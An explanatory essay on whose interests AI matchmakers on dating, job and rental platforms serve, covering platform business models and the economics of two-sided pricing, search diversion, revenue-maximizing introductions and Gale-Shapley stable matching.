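# Whose interests an AI matchmaker serves when the platform profits from the match

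## How matching platforms work and who pays them

A matching platform is a business that introduces people to possible partners, employers or homes. Examples include dating apps such as Tinder and Hinge, job boards, and rental sites. Economists call these two-sided platforms because they bring together two groups that each value the presence of the other. A job board, for example, needs both applicants and employers with vacancies to be useful to either group. Many platforms now run an AI matchmaker, a system that predicts who suits whom and chooses whom each participant sees. A participant is any person or firm looking for a match, on either side.

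A platform's financial interests can conflict with what its participants want. The simplest case is a dating subscription, which usually costs around $30 a month, according to Tan's *You don’t need to swipe right. AI is transforming dating apps*. A subscriber who finds a partner stops paying. Suppose subscribers who haven't found a partner have a one-in-four chance of giving up each month. They would pay for four months on average, or $120. If the platform finds someone the right partner in the first month, it collects $30 and forgoes an average of $90.

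That loss is limited because frustrated users also leave, and successful matches may bring in new customers. Justin McLeod, then chief executive of Hinge, cited word of mouth when he denied to Fortune (2024) that Hinge's algorithm steers users toward paid accounts. He said that people who go on more dates tell their friends, and that user growth is "the lifeblood of our company." In the invented example, the platform breaks even if every four quick successes bring in three new subscribers by word of mouth. If they bring in fewer, the platform earns more from a slower search.

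### The steps of an introduction

Before a platform can introduce two participants, by showing or recommending one to the other, it needs information about both. Tinder initially asks only for location, gender, age, and preferences about distance, age and gender. Participants can add interests, and Tinder also uses cues from photos, so someone who likes pictures taken at festivals will be shown more people pictured at festivals. The platform decides what to ask and which preferences participants can express for free. In 2024, Hinge's free version accepted preferences only on location, age, ethnicity, religion and distance, according to Fortune. Bumble includes "advanced filters" in its paid tiers. Platforms can thus charge people to supply information that would help the matchmaker.

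AI has changed this step more than any other. Some services replace the form with a conversation, which can reveal things that a list of hobbies omits. Others help participants present themselves. In Axios' *Bumble plans a reset to lure Gen Z back* (2026), Bumble's founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, described an assistant that helps users create and improve their profiles. According to Tinder's *Photo Insights*, Tinder offers to scan a participant's camera roll on their phone and suggests the kind of photos that tend to perform well. These tools let the platform influence the evidence that potential matches use to judge a participant.

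The platform then makes predictions about possible matches, mostly from whom each person liked or passed over and who liked or passed over them. Tinder says that it constantly adjusts whom people see according to how often members like or reject each profile. It once used an Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess that rises or falls with each result, but says it has replaced this with a system that considers more information. Participants never see the estimates or what the system is predicting, which could be a like, a reply, a long conversation or a later outcome.

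The platform has most power when it chooses whom to show. Tinder prioritizes active people, especially those active at the same moment, and tells users that using the app is the most important thing they can do to improve their chances. This makes sense because nobody gains from seeing an abandoned profile, but it also rewards engagement, meaning how often and how long participants use the app. Someone who checks the app once a week will be less prominent, regardless of suitability. Hinge has a separate feed, Standouts, for the profiles that get the most attention. Platforms can also change how they present people. SextechGuide's *Dating Appdates (Nov 2026)* (2026) describes an Indian app, Wavelength, in which an AI voice pitches a candidate before the participant sees any photos. Participants can judge the people they are shown, but they have no way of knowing whom the platform left out,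 so they can't tell whether they missed a good introduction.

If both people accept, they have a match. In dating, this usually means only that each has liked the other, and it may not lead to anything. The platform sees all of this. It can also change how soon a like reaches the other person, or charge that person to see who sent it.

A platform has less information about how things go after a match, but it can still count messages. *Tinder revolutionized dating, then stopped innovating* (Umoh, 2026) reports that when Spencer Rascoff took over at Tinder and its parent company, Match Group, he asked employees what success looked like. Those who had an answer often cited quarterly profit targets. Rascoff introduced a measure called "sparks", the number of conversations between matched users that reach at least six back-and-forth exchanges, because Tinder's analysis of millions of messages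 had linked that threshold to flirting and plans to meet. Sparks are closer to what participants want than a profit target is, but the measure misses couples who swap phone numbers after three messages and marry a year later, and it counts pairs who chat for a month and never meet.

The last step is the lasting match, a relationship, job or tenancy that ends the search. A dating platform usually sees only that someone has deleted the app, which could mean a wedding or exhaustion. The industry calls the second possibility the "cycle of despair", in which, as Tan describes it, people burn out, delete the app and download it again months later. Unless the platform asks, and people answer honestly, it has little data on the one outcome that most participants care about. Even a well-intentioned platform would have to train its matchmaker largely on the earlier steps.

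### Why a person is harder to recommend than a film

A film service only has to estimate the chance that a viewer will enjoy a film. A dating platform has to estimate both the chance that Ann will like Ben if she sees him and the chance that Ben will like Ann, because either can turn the other down. If the two are roughly independent, the chance of a match is their product.

P(match) = P(Ann likes Ben) × P(Ben likes Ann)

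Suppose Ann would like Ben with probability 0.9, but he would like her with probability 0.02, so their chance of matching is 0.018. She would like Carl with probability 0.5 and he would like her with probability 0.4, so their chance is 0.20. A ranking based only on Ann's preferences, like those used to recommend films, would show her Ben first, although she is about eleven times as likely to match with Carl.

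Unlike a film, which a million people can watch on the same night, a person can respond to only a limited number of others. If a thousand participants all have Ben as their best prospect and the platform shows him to every one of them, most will hear nothing, because Ben can answer perhaps ten. Economists call it congestion when a platform directs too many participants to the same few people or openings, and it can happen even when each recommendation looks sensible by itself. To avoid congestion, the platform has to choose introductions jointly and accept that some people will not see their first choice.

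Successful recommendations also affect subscriptions differently on film and matching platforms. A viewer who loves a film keeps the subscription, and the film stays in the catalogue. When a match lasts, two people leave the pool, so the platform loses any fees they were paying and other users have fewer people to choose from.

The measure a platform maximises can matter as much as its motives. Suppose Ann has a 0.20 chance of matching with someone like Carl and a 0.10 chance with someone like Dan, but only one in a hundred matches with someone like Carl would last, against one in twenty with someone like Dan. An introduction to Carl then has a 0.002 chance of leading to a lasting match, and an introduction to Dan has a 0.005 chance. A system that maximises matches would show Ann Carl's profile, even if nobody intended to prolong her search. The figures that companies publish mostly count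 matches, so they don't show whether more people found partners. Match Group's chief operating officer told Tan that reprogramming Hinge's algorithm with generative AI had raised the number of matches by 15%, and Umoh reports a 14% rise over a year at Tinder.

### Ways of charging

Platforms combine several ways of charging, and each ties their income to a different step.

| Method | Who pays | What brings in money | Effect of a lasting match on income |
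|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Participants still searching | Each further week or month | Payments stop |
| Advertising | Advertisers | Time and attention | Two fewer people see the adverts |
| Paid visibility | Participants or firms that want more exposure | Each boost or promoted listing | That buyer has no more need of it |
| Pay per introduction | Participants | Each introduction or date | No further sales to that person |
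| Contract price | Participant | One agreed sum for the whole search | No loss, and the platform saves further work |
| Success fee | Participant, employer or landlord | The lasting match itself | The fee falls due |
| Employer or landlord fees | The firm or owner | A listing, a click, an applicant or a signed contract | Depends on which of these the fee is for |

The large dating apps give away the basic service and sell extras, usually by subscription. Tan reports that the 20% of Match Group users who pay account for 97% of its revenue. At that ratio, an average paying user brings in about 130 times as much as an average free one. Free users still matter to the business because they are many of the people subscribers hope to meet. Umoh reports that Tinder had 8.5 million payers and about $457 million in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. That is at most about $18 a month per payer.

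Attention is limited, so when one participant pays for more visibility, others become less visible. The people who see the promoted profile have not asked for it, and it may suit them less well than the one it displaced.

Success fees tie payment to the result the participant wants, and recruiters commonly charge them to employers. They are harder to collect in dating. A hire is recorded in a contract and on a payroll, but a couple can delete the app without telling the platform they are together, and even they may not know for a year whether the relationship will last. Charging per introduction is a compromise, because the platform can observe an introduction, and an introduction is closer to what the participant wants than another month of access.

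### AI matchmakers on offer in late 2026

Companies that sell subscriptions have been losing subscribers, which gives them a reason to try new products. Bumble's paying users fell 16.4% to 3.2 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to KSL's *Bumble to go private in $1.3 billion deal*. In October it agreed to sell itself to the investment company Ithaca Holdings for a small fraction of its 2021 valuation of $14 billion. Wolfe Herd told Axios that users feel the swipe has "degraded their love lives." Most of the new products show the participant a few chosen people instead of an endless queue.

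Tinder's version is called Chemistry. Tinder tested it in Australia and New Zealand and extended it to the United States and Canada in March 2026 (International Business Times UK, *Tinder's Answer to Dating App Burnout*, 2026). It draws on a user's profile, activity in the app, answers to a set of questions and, for those who agree, camera roll. eWeek's *Tinder’s Biggest Update in Years Lets AI Curate Dating Matches* reports that users receive one curated recommendation a day. They answer the questions once and can view or delete what the system has inferred about them, according to Tinder's *AI-powered matching*. On its help page, *Chemistry*, Tinder promises profiles "with a high chance of sparking a conversation", which is close to what Rascoff's staff now measure. The page lists no price. Tan reported in late 2025 that the service would be free at first and that Tinder could begin charging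 later. For now, Chemistry is a feature of an app that earns most of its income from subscriptions, and an introduction made through it affects that income in the same way as any other.

Bumble's assistant, Bee, moves further away from swiping. Participants opt in to Dates, a part of the app where they talk to Bee by text or voice about their values, relationship goals and how they communicate. When the system finds a pair, it notifies both people and summarizes why they might suit each other (The Next Web, 2026). By mid-2026, Bumble had opened Dates only to a small group of invited members in New York. When Tan wrote, the company had not settled on a business model for AI matchmaking but said it might charge per match. Bumble would then earn money when both people accepted the match, whether or not they ever met.

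Known, a San Francisco startup, charges per date. In 2025, one customer, Emma Inge, spent 20 minutes on the phone with its AI matchmaker, and a week later Known offered her a date at a bar for a one-time fee of $25. *AI Dating App* (Song, 2026) reports that the interview had grown to 30 minutes by October 2026. Celeste Amadon, a co-founder, told Tan that charging this way was "more incentivizing to actually get people out in the real world" than a monthly subscription. That seems right, since Known earns nothing while a customer browses, and $25 is a little less than a month's subscription to a typical app. But the fee doesn't depend on what happens after the date. Inge and her date talked for two hours and exchanged numbers, and then he stopped replying. Known would have earned the same $25 if they had married, and because they didn't, it could still sell her another date. Sitch, another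 startup, sells introductions in sets, so its customers pay even earlier in the process.

Overtone is the newest of these services and the one with the closest ties to an incumbent. It began as a project inside Hinge, and McLeod left the company in December 2025 to found it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Hinge's founder and CEO is stepping down*, reports that Match Group would lead Overtone's first funding round and planned to hold a "substantial ownership position", with Rascoff on the board. In July 2026 Match Group shared news that Overtone had a waitlist. If Overtone finds people partners faster than Hinge does, Match Group gains through its stake but loses subscriptions at Hinge and Tinder, a loss that an investor with no dating apps would not face.

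## What two-sided market theory says about prices and steering

The theory of why a platform might let some people in free goes back to the early 2000s, chiefly to Bernard Caillaud and Bruno Jullien (2003), Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole (2003, 2006) and Mark Armstrong (2006). They all start from the fact that changing the price for one group changes what membership is worth to the other. In a comment for US Justice Department hearings, the economist David Evans gave the example of a singles club. If the club charges women too much, too few women come for the club to attract men.

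### Pricing two sides together

Caillaud and Jullien studied the "chicken and egg" problem of how a new platform attracts anyone. In a simple example from Weyl's *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms* (2009), the price of joining is ½, and everyone would get a benefit of 1 from a full platform and nothing from an empty one. If people expect the others to join, each gains ½ by joining too. If they expect the others to stay away, each would lose ½ by joining, so nobody does. A platform can avoid this problem by making its price depend on who joins. Known's $25 fee per date works this way, because a customer in a city with no other customers pays nothing.

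Once both sides are willing to join, the platform has to decide what to charge each. In the simplest case in Armstrong, *Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, a monopoly sets the price for one side as follows.

price = cost of serving a member − benefit that member brings to the other side + markup for market power

Take a dating service with 60 men and 100 women, where serving one more woman costs $10. Each man would pay 20 cents more for a service with one more woman on it, so her arrival lets the platform collect another $12 from the men without losing any of them. To attract her, though, it has to lower the women's price slightly, and the 100 women already there will pay the lower price too. If the cut is 5 cents, the platform loses $5, and that loss is the markup in the formula. Adding her just breaks even at a price of

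10 − 12 + 5 = $3

She pays $7 less than she costs to serve. A planner who cared only about total benefit would leave out the markup and pay her $2 to join. If the men didn't care how many women there were, she would pay $15. If each man valued her arrival at 30 cents, the platform would pay her $3 to join. A low or zero price is therefore weak evidence that a platform puts that side's interests first, since it may only mean that the other side will pay a lot to meet them.

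### The participant on the verge of leaving

Armstrong assumes that every man gains the same 20 cents when another woman joins. Weyl drops this assumption and finds a second way that profit distorts prices, using an argument Michael Spence made about product quality in 1975. A monopolist choosing a product's quality focuses on customers who are undecided about buying, because loyal customers will buy anyway.

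On a two-sided platform, much of the quality that one side pays for is the people on the other side. If the platform charges all men the same price, then when another woman joins, it can raise that price only by what her arrival is worth to the man closest to leaving. Say her arrival is worth 20 cents to the average man but only 5 cents to the man closest to leaving. With 60 men, the platform collects $3 for her arrival, although it is worth $12 to them in total. With the same cost and markup, it charges women $12 instead of the $3 it would charge if it could collect that full value. Because of this $9 difference, called the Spence distortion, fewer women join than the men would collectively pay for.

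The distortion can also go the other way. In Weyl's example, a newspaper's loyal readers dislike advertising more than the readers who are close to cancelling do. The newspaper caters to the second group and prints too many adverts. Weyl offers this as an illustration, without data. The distortion disappears in Armstrong's model, where members of the same side differ only in how much they like belonging to the platform for its own sake.

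How much browsing a dating app offers depends largely on which subscribers are about to cancel. If they are casual browsers who want plenty of new faces, the app will give committed subscribers more browsing than they would choose. If they are people tired of swiping, the same reasoning favours fewer and better introductions. Bumble's loss of subscribers may be an example of the second case. Charging people different prices would let a platform take more account of its loyal members, but the effect on who meets whom is hard to predict. Gomes and Pavan model a platform that customizes its prices and find that requiring uniform prices can make matches either better or worse targeted.

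### What counting partners leaves out

In the models so far, the only thing that matters about the other side is how many people are on it, as Weyl states explicitly. In the Rochet–Tirole model he builds on, each member meets everyone on the other side or a random selection of them, and everyone there is equally valuable. This describes cardholders and shops reasonably well, but Marx and Schummer (2021), in *Revenue from matching platforms*, point to two things it omits about couples. Matches are exclusive, so once Ben is with Ann he is unavailable to anyone else, and people differ in whom they want. Peitz and Sato (2025), in *Asymmetric Platform Oligopoly*, allow for effects within a group, so that more men can make an app worse for men, but their users still choose a platform rather than a partner.

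These omissions matter when asking whose interests a matchmaker serves. If all partners are equally good, the platform has no better partner to withhold, so we can't use a pricing formula that assumes this to predict whether a platform would delay or distort a good introduction.

### Sorting people by price

A platform can use prices to influence who meets whom, even if it knows nothing about its users. In the monopoly model of Ettore Damiano and Hao Li, as Marx and Schummer describe it, a matchmaker sells entry to several clubs at different prices and pairs the members of each club at random. People know how desirable they are, and everyone agrees on who is desirable. The most desirable people gain the most from a desirable partner, so they will pay the most to join a club of similarly desirable people. The result is rough assortative matching, in which people pair up with others of similar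 rank.

Suppose people's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on both sides, and each partner in a couple gets a benefit equal to the two scores multiplied together. Random pairing gives an average benefit of 0.25, and pairing people with equal scores gives 0.333. Now suppose the platform opens a free club and a second one that costs 0.25, and pairs members at random within each. Moving to the paid club is worth 0.4 to someone who scores 0.8 and 0.1 to someone who scores 0.2, so people who score above 0.5 join it and the rest choose the free one. Without using any data, the platform raises the average benefit to 0.3125, which is three quarters of the possible improvement.

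But it can earn more by closing the free club. People who score 0.5 would then have no free alternative and would pay up to 0.375 to join the paid club. If the platform charges that, the same people join, its revenue rises by half, and everyone in the bottom half goes without introductions. The platform shuts them out because a free club limits what it can charge the others, not to prolong anyone's search.

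*Competing Matchmaking* (Damiano and Li, 2005) shows that two competing matchmakers can serve more people than a monopoly and still produce less total value, because price competition lets too many people into the better of the two pools.

All this relies on people agreeing about who is desirable, and on desirable people being the ones willing to pay. If willingness to pay mostly reflects income, an expensive club will be full of rich people. An AI matchmaker also has less need to sort people by price, since it can estimate from behaviour what Damiano and Li's matchmaker has to learn from people's choice of club.

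### Fees charged per match

Marx and Schummer show that a platform that charges for each match need not charge more to the scarce side, even though people on that side have more options and do better out of the market. In their example, one man and ten women each draw a separate value between 0 and 1 for each possible partner, and refuse any match worth less than their fee. If only the man is charged, and his fee is 0.5, a match happens when he values at least one of the women above 0.5. If only the women are charged, at the same fee, a match happens when at least one of them values him above 0.5. When the values are evenly spread, the chance of a match is over 99.9% either way, so the platform gains nothing by charging him instead of them.

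The result changes when tastes are alike. If all ten women value the man equally, a fee of 0.5 on the women fails half the time, because either all of them will pay it or none will. The platform should then charge the man. If he regards the women as interchangeable, it should charge the women. But when people have to pay an entry fee before they learn whom they like, a platform can charge each side its expected gain, which usually means a higher fee for the scarce side.

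Marx and Schummer don't specify how people find each other. They require only that the outcome depends on who is acceptable to whom at the given prices and how each person ranks the acceptable partners. Under a flat fee, the platform wants as many matches as possible, so it has no reason to hide a partner if that would lose a match. The fee itself prevents some worthwhile matches, since a man who faces a fee of 0.5 will turn down a woman he values at 0.4. The platform also earns the same from an excellent match as from one barely worth the fee, so it has little direct reason to look for the excellent one.

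### Why an intermediary would send people to the wrong place first

*Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) models an intermediary that controls how customers are introduced to two shops. The intermediary knows which shop each customer would prefer, but customers can't tell the shops apart until they have visited one, and every visit takes some effort. The intermediary collects a fee for each visit and decides how often to send customers to their preferred shop first.

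In a simple example, 100 potential customers have costs per visit spread evenly from $0 to $10. Each would get $8 of benefit from their preferred shop and $2 from the other. If the intermediary always sends people to their preferred shop first, the 80 whose costs are below $8 use the service. Twenty of them have costs below $2 and visit both shops regardless of the directions, while the other 60 visit only their preferred shop. If the preferred shop pays the intermediary $1 a visit and the other pays $3, the intermediary earns $140.

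If the directions are no better than a coin toss and customers know it, 20 of them leave because they expect shopping to take too much effort. Of the 40 remaining customers who would have visited only their favourite shop, half go to the wrong shop first, buy something there, and then go on to the right one. The intermediary earns $180, which is more than it earned with perfect directions, even though it has lost a quarter of its customers. If the fees are reversed, so that the preferred shop pays $3 and the other pays $1, the intermediary earns $260 with perfect directions and $220 with the coin toss.

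Economists call it steering when an intermediary directs people to the options that pay it more. Estate agents have an incentive to steer when some listings pay a higher commission, and economists have measured how they respond. Whether steering is profitable depends on the difference in fees and on how many customers are close to leaving, compared with how many would put up with another visit.

Hagiu and Jullien's draft contains two further motives. Sending more visitors to the less popular shop narrows the gap between the shops' profits, which helps an intermediary that has to charge both the same fee and wants both to join. It also brings each shop more customers who are not very keen, which pushes prices down and attracts more people to the service. The abstract of the published version, Hagiu and Jullien (2011), mentions only extra visits and influence over the shops' decisions as motives.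 Worse directions always hurt customers if prices and the choice of shops stay fixed. Total welfare can still rise, because customers ignore the shops' gains when deciding whether to make another visit.

Much of this depends on customers knowing how good the directions are. If they didn't, the intermediary would gain by making the directions worse once people had arrived. Customers would anticipate this, and Hagiu and Jullien show that the intermediary then couldn't sustain any useful level of accuracy. It therefore wants to commit publicly to a level of accuracy. Dating apps are closer to the case where customers can't judge the directions, since their users can't see whom the platform passed over. Reputation might replace a public commitment if people use a service repeatedly, but Hagiu and Jullien leave that for later work.

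Charging customers an entry fee makes diversion less attractive because the platform loses the fee from each customer who leaves, but it usually doesn't remove the motive entirely. Hagiu and Jullien, in *Search Diversion and Platform Competition*, also find that when platforms charge fixed entry fees, competing platforms divert as much as a monopoly would. A monthly subscription differs in giving the platform an incentive to prolong a search, which Gieselmann (2025) models in *(Mis-)Matchmaker*.

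The shops also differ from partners and homes, because a customer who buys from the wrong shop can still buy from the right one, whereas a tenant who takes the wrong flat won't usually rent the right one as well. The model seems meant for things people see while looking for what they want. On a matching platform, the closest equivalents are adverts and paid boosts.

### How much value revenue maximization can destroy

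*Disrupting Bipartite Trading Networks* (D'Amico-Wong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) puts limits on how bad the result of a platform's steering can be in markets where each buyer wants one item and each seller has one. Some buyers already know some sellers. The platform can introduce others, and it takes a share of the price only when it introduced the buyer to the seller. It doesn't set prices, which settle at the highest level at which supply still meets demand.

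The smallest example has two buyers and two sellers, here two tenants and two landlords. Priya knows neither landlord and would pay $1,000 a month for either flat. Quentin already knows the first landlord and would pay $1,000 a month for that flat, but only $100 for the second. The platform serves them best by introducing Priya to the second landlord. Each flat then goes to a tenant who values it at $1,000 a month, for a total of $2,000, but the platform earns a commission only on Priya's rent because Quentin needs no introduction.

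The platform earns more by introducing Priya to the first landlord and Quentin to the second. Priya takes the first flat at $1,000 and Quentin takes the second at $100. The total value falls by $900 to $1,100, but the platform now earns commission on all of it, $100 more in rent than before. The second landlord bears the loss, because rents in this model leave the tenants with no surplus in either case.

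D'Amico-Wong and colleagues define the "price of revenue maximization" as the worst such ratio in any market, dividing the highest achievable value by the value when the platform maximizes revenue. In the example it is 2,000/1,100, or about 1.8, and it approaches 2 as the second flat becomes worthless to Quentin. The worst case is therefore at least 2. They also prove that it is no more than

1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)

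where k is the number of people on the smaller side. This comes to about 6.2 for 100 people and 15.4 for a million. They conjecture that the true figure is 2, which would mean that a platform could never destroy more than half of the achievable value. The question was still open when Ma (2026), in *Pricing, Matching, and Bundling*, returned to it.

If each buyer considers all the items equally good, the loss disappears and the introductions that maximize revenue also maximize total value. The conflict arises only when buyers value some items more than others, which is also when a matchmaker is useful. To find the most profitable introductions, the platform would have to know what every buyer would pay and who already knows whom, as D'Amico-Wong and colleagues assume. They prove that the problem is computationally intractable in general even with that information, so a real platform would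 have to settle for an approximation. Their bounds also depend on buyers paying sellers a market price. That assumption suits rented homes and jobs with negotiable pay, but people on a dating app don't pay each other, so the bounds don't measure how much value they could lose to the platform's steering.

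## What the theorems on stable matching and truthful reporting promise

Economists who study matching often leave prices out. They ask which couples would stay together if everyone were free to look for other partners, and whether people have reason to lie about whom they want. The field began in 1962 with Gale and Shapley's *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (reprinted in 2013). Colleges had to guess how many of the students they admitted would come, and applicants feared that calling a college their third choice would hurt their chances there. Gale and Shapley proposed a procedure called deferred acceptance to address these problems.

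It produces a stable matching, which is a set of pairs in which no two people would both rather be with each other, and nobody would rather be unmatched. An unstable matching tends not to last, because two people who prefer each other can leave their partners. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2012), in its background paper for the economics prize that Shapley shared with Alvin Roth, credited stability with encouraging people to take part voluntarily. *The Economics of Matching* (Roth, 1982) mentions professional sports drafts as an exception, since a drafted player may negotiate only with the team that picked him, a restriction nobody can impose on couples.

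### Two couples and two stable answers

Take a market with two people on each side, all of whom would rather have either partner than nobody.

| Participant | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | X | Y |
| B | Y | X |
| X | B | A |
| Y | A | B |

Suppose A and B propose, A to X and B to Y. X would rather have B, but B hasn't asked, so X provisionally holds A's proposal. Y would rather have A, who hasn't asked either, so Y holds B's. Nobody has been refused, so the procedure ends with A matched to X and B to Y. A and B have their first choices, and X and Y have their second.

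If X and Y propose instead, X asks B and Y asks A. A and B each receive only one proposal and hold it, so this time X and Y get their first choices.

Both results are stable. In the first, X would rather be with B, but B is matched with Y and prefers to stay. In the second, A would rather be with X, but X is matched with B and prefers to stay. So if everyone is honest, whoever chooses the proposing side decides which side gets the matches it prefers. Gale and Shapley discussed the same pattern with two applicants and two colleges, and favoured the applicants because colleges exist for students. No comparable principle settles the choice on a dating app, where both sides are customers. If one side brings in more revenue, the operator has a commercial reason to let that side propose, and the result will still be stable.

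Larger markets can have stable matchings that compromise between the two sides. In one of Gale and Shapley's examples, three men and three women have three stable matchings. One gives every man his first choice and every woman her last, another does the reverse, and the third gives everyone their second choice. Deferred acceptance finds only the first two, so a matchmaker would need a different procedure to treat both sides alike.

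### Why a stable matching exists and whom it favours

Each proposer starts by asking their favourite. Each receiver holds the best proposal so far and refuses the rest. Refused proposers ask the next person on their list, and this continues until every proposer is either being held or has nobody left to ask. The process ends in a market of any size, because nobody asks the same person twice. With 100 people on each side and complete lists, it takes at most 9,802 rounds.

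To see that the result is stable, suppose John prefers Mary to his wife. He must have proposed to Mary earlier, and she must have rejected him for someone she liked better. Receivers only change partners for someone they prefer, so Mary still has a partner she prefers to John and won't leave that person for him.

The result is also the best stable matching for every proposer. Call someone a possible partner for Ben if at least one stable matching pairs them. Suppose Ann is the first person to refuse a proposer for whom she is a possible partner, and that she refuses Ben in favour of Carl. None of Carl's possible partners has refused him yet, so he prefers Ann to any other possible partner. A stable matching that paired Ann with Ben would have to pair Carl with another of his possible partners. But Ann and Carl would both rather be together, so that matching can't be stable. This contradicts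 the assumption that Ann is a possible partner for Ben, so no proposer is ever refused by a possible partner. Receivers, by contrast, get the worst of their possible partners.

The guarantee depends on having two separate sides. Gale and Shapley showed this with four boys choosing roommates. The first boy's top choice is the second, the second's is the third, the third's is the first, and all three put the fourth last. Whoever rooms with the fourth boy is the top choice of one of the other two. He and that boy would both rather room together, so no arrangement is stable. An app for gay men or lesbians also matches people within a single pool, so a stable matching may not exist even if the app knows everyone's preferences perfectly.

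### Who can gain by lying

Go back to the two couples, with A and B proposing, and let X list only B.

1. A asks X, who refuses. B asks Y, who holds the proposal.
2. A asks Y, who prefers A and drops B.
3. B asks X, who accepts.

X now has B, their first choice, instead of A, their second. Y has gained too, without doing anything. But X took a risk. If Y had preferred B to A, Y would have kept B, and both A and X would have ended up alone. So the lie is worth trying only if X knows something about Y's tastes. Roth proved that receivers at least never gain by misstating their first choice, since they can do no better than accept if that person proposes.

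A procedure is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Roth proved that no procedure that always gives a stable matching is strategy-proof for everyone, and the two couples show why. When all four are honest, the procedure has to choose one of the two stable matchings. If it chooses the one that A and B prefer, X can list only B. The only stable matching is then the one that X and Y prefer, so the procedure has to produce it. If it chooses the other, A can gain in the same way by listing only X. Roth's proof uses three people on each side because in his model everyone has to rank everybody.

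Honesty is easy to secure if stability doesn't matter. Roth's example is a queue in which the first man gets his favourite woman, the second gets his favourite of those left, and so on. The men have no reason to lie, and neither do the women, because their preferences don't affect the matches. But some of the resulting couples may break up, because a woman and another man may prefer each other to their assigned partners.

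### Why proposers can afford to be honest

Dubins and Freedman (1981), in *Machiavelli and the Gale-Shapley Algorithm*, and Roth independently proved that no proposer can gain by lying when the other participants are honest. Intuitively, a proposer loses nothing by asking someone who is likely to refuse, because after a refusal the next person on the list will still consider the proposal on its merits.

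Dubins and Freedman imagine a student called Machiavelli, who waits in the hall until all the other students have found a university. One university is still empty, and the procedure stops as soon as someone applies there. Suppose that if Machiavelli is honest, his first two choices refuse him and he ends up at his third. Could he get his second choice by skipping the first?

Applying to fewer universities leads to fewer refusals. Every move that follows when he applies only to his second choice also follows eventually when he applies to his first and second. If the shorter list got him into his second choice, the procedure would end with someone filling the empty university. The honest list would then fill it too, and the procedure would stop before he reached his third choice. But he did reach his third choice, so the shorter list can't get him into his second. Applying to worse universities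 along the way only adds refusals.

Groups of proposers can do slightly better than individuals. They can't all gain by colluding, but David Gale showed Dubins and Freedman a case in which one colluder gains and the other loses nothing. When all three students are truthful, student C applies to university V, which drops student B. B then displaces student A from another university, A applies to V, and V drops C. C ends up at the remaining university, W, which would have taken C anyway. If C lies by skipping V and applying straight to W, both A and B get their first choices, which leaves the universities worse off. An operator could produce the same result without anyone lying by never showing V to C.

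Employers who fill several jobs don't have this protection. Roth (1985), in *The College Admissions Problem Is Not Equivalent to the Marriage Problem*, proved that no stable procedure makes honesty safe for colleges that admit several students, even if the colleges propose. Honesty is still safe for students when they propose, and Roth's 1982 paper gives a practical reason to let them. Institutions often have to rank people by exam scores or other criteria that a court can examine, so they have less room to lie than individuals do. This is a good argument for letting job seekers propose, but it doesn't help decide which side should propose in dating.

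Receivers who know enough about everyone else can reverse the advantage of proposing. Bailey and Tovey (2025), in *On the Gale-Shapley Algorithm for Stable Matchings*, assume that people act strategically but are no more dishonest than they need to be. They find that when men propose, every equilibrium (where nobody can gain by changing only their own list) gives the women their best stable matching. X's lie had the same effect in the small market. Roth (1984), in *Misrepresentation and Stability in the Marriage Problem*, had already shown that when people misreport in equilibrium, the resulting matching is still stable under their true preferences.

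### Why lying matters less in large markets

X could gain only because there were two stable matchings. Someone who has the same partner in every stable matching can't do better by lying if the others are honest. Immorlica and Mahdian (2003) proved in *Marriage, Honesty, and Stability* that almost everyone in a large market is in this position if the people on one side have short lists.

The idea came from the programme that assigns new American doctors to hospitals. Roth and Elliott Peranson studied its records in 1999 and found that very few doctors or hospitals could have gained by lying. According to Immorlica and Mahdian's account of that study, at most 21 of the 24,749 applicants in 1996 could have changed their match by submitting false preferences. Roth and Peranson suspected this was because nobody can interview everywhere. Applicants ranked about 15 programmes in a market with about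 20,000 positions.

Immorlica and Mahdian's model has *n* men and *n* women. Each man ranks *k* women chosen at random, with popular women more likely to appear, and the women can rank the men in any way at all. As the market grows, the share of women with more than one stable husband shrinks towards zero. If all the women are equally popular, the expected number of such women is at most

e^(k+1) + k²

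however large the market is. For lists of three names, this comes to about 64 women, whether the town has a thousand women or a million. For lists of 15 it comes to about 8.9 million, which says nothing useful about a market with 20,000 jobs. The case for honesty among the doctors therefore rests on Roth and Peranson's records and simulations more than on this bound.

Unequal numbers also make lying less useful. *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets* (Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno, 2017) studies markets in which tastes are random and one side is larger. Even the slightest imbalance leaves essentially one stable matching. People on the smaller side get one of their top choices, and those on the larger side either stay single or do almost no better than with a random partner. The paper's 2013 version shows that with *n* men and *n* + 1 women, the men's partners rank no lower than 3 log *n* on average,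 which for 1,000 men is about 21st on a list of 1,001. This holds in every stable matching, including the one produced when the women propose.

One extra woman can thus matter more than which side proposes. In the pricing models, a platform charges women less because men will pay to meet them. If the lower price brings in more women, it can also determine which side gets its top choices, though neither side would see this in the app's rules.

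The smaller side's advantage depends on people ranking a large part of the market. In *Which Random Matching Markets Exhibit a Stark Effect of Competition?*, Kanoria, Min and Qian (2020) study markets where people rank only those they are connected to, and find that the advantage disappears when lists are moderately short. A dating app controls how many profiles each participant sees, so it has some influence over whether being on the smaller side helps. Both results also rely on random tastes. If most men want the same few women, those women do well regardless of how many men and women there are.

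### Misreporting when honesty is safe

People sometimes misreport their preferences even when they can't gain by it. In a laboratory experiment by Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez (2006), participants played students applying to schools and earned money according to the school they got. Under deferred acceptance with students proposing, more than a quarter misreported their preferences. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer (2021) found misreporting among real applicants to graduate programmes in psychology in Israel. Applicants could rank the same programme with and without funding, and many ranked the unfunded place higher. They are unlikely to have preferred it, since the funding came with no conditions.

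Work by Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2018) suggests one reason, that honesty is safe but not obviously safe. Suppose A wants X but is tempted to ask Y first, because Y seems easier to get. Whatever the others have listed, asking X first never leaves A worse off than asking Y first. But lying can look better if A compares the worst result of asking X first, where both X and Y refuse, with the best result of asking Y first, where Y refuses and X then says yes. That comparison is misleading because it assumes bad luck in one case and good luck in the other. To see that honesty is safe, A has to work this out or trust someone who has. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski show that, in general, no stable procedure makes honesty obviously safe.

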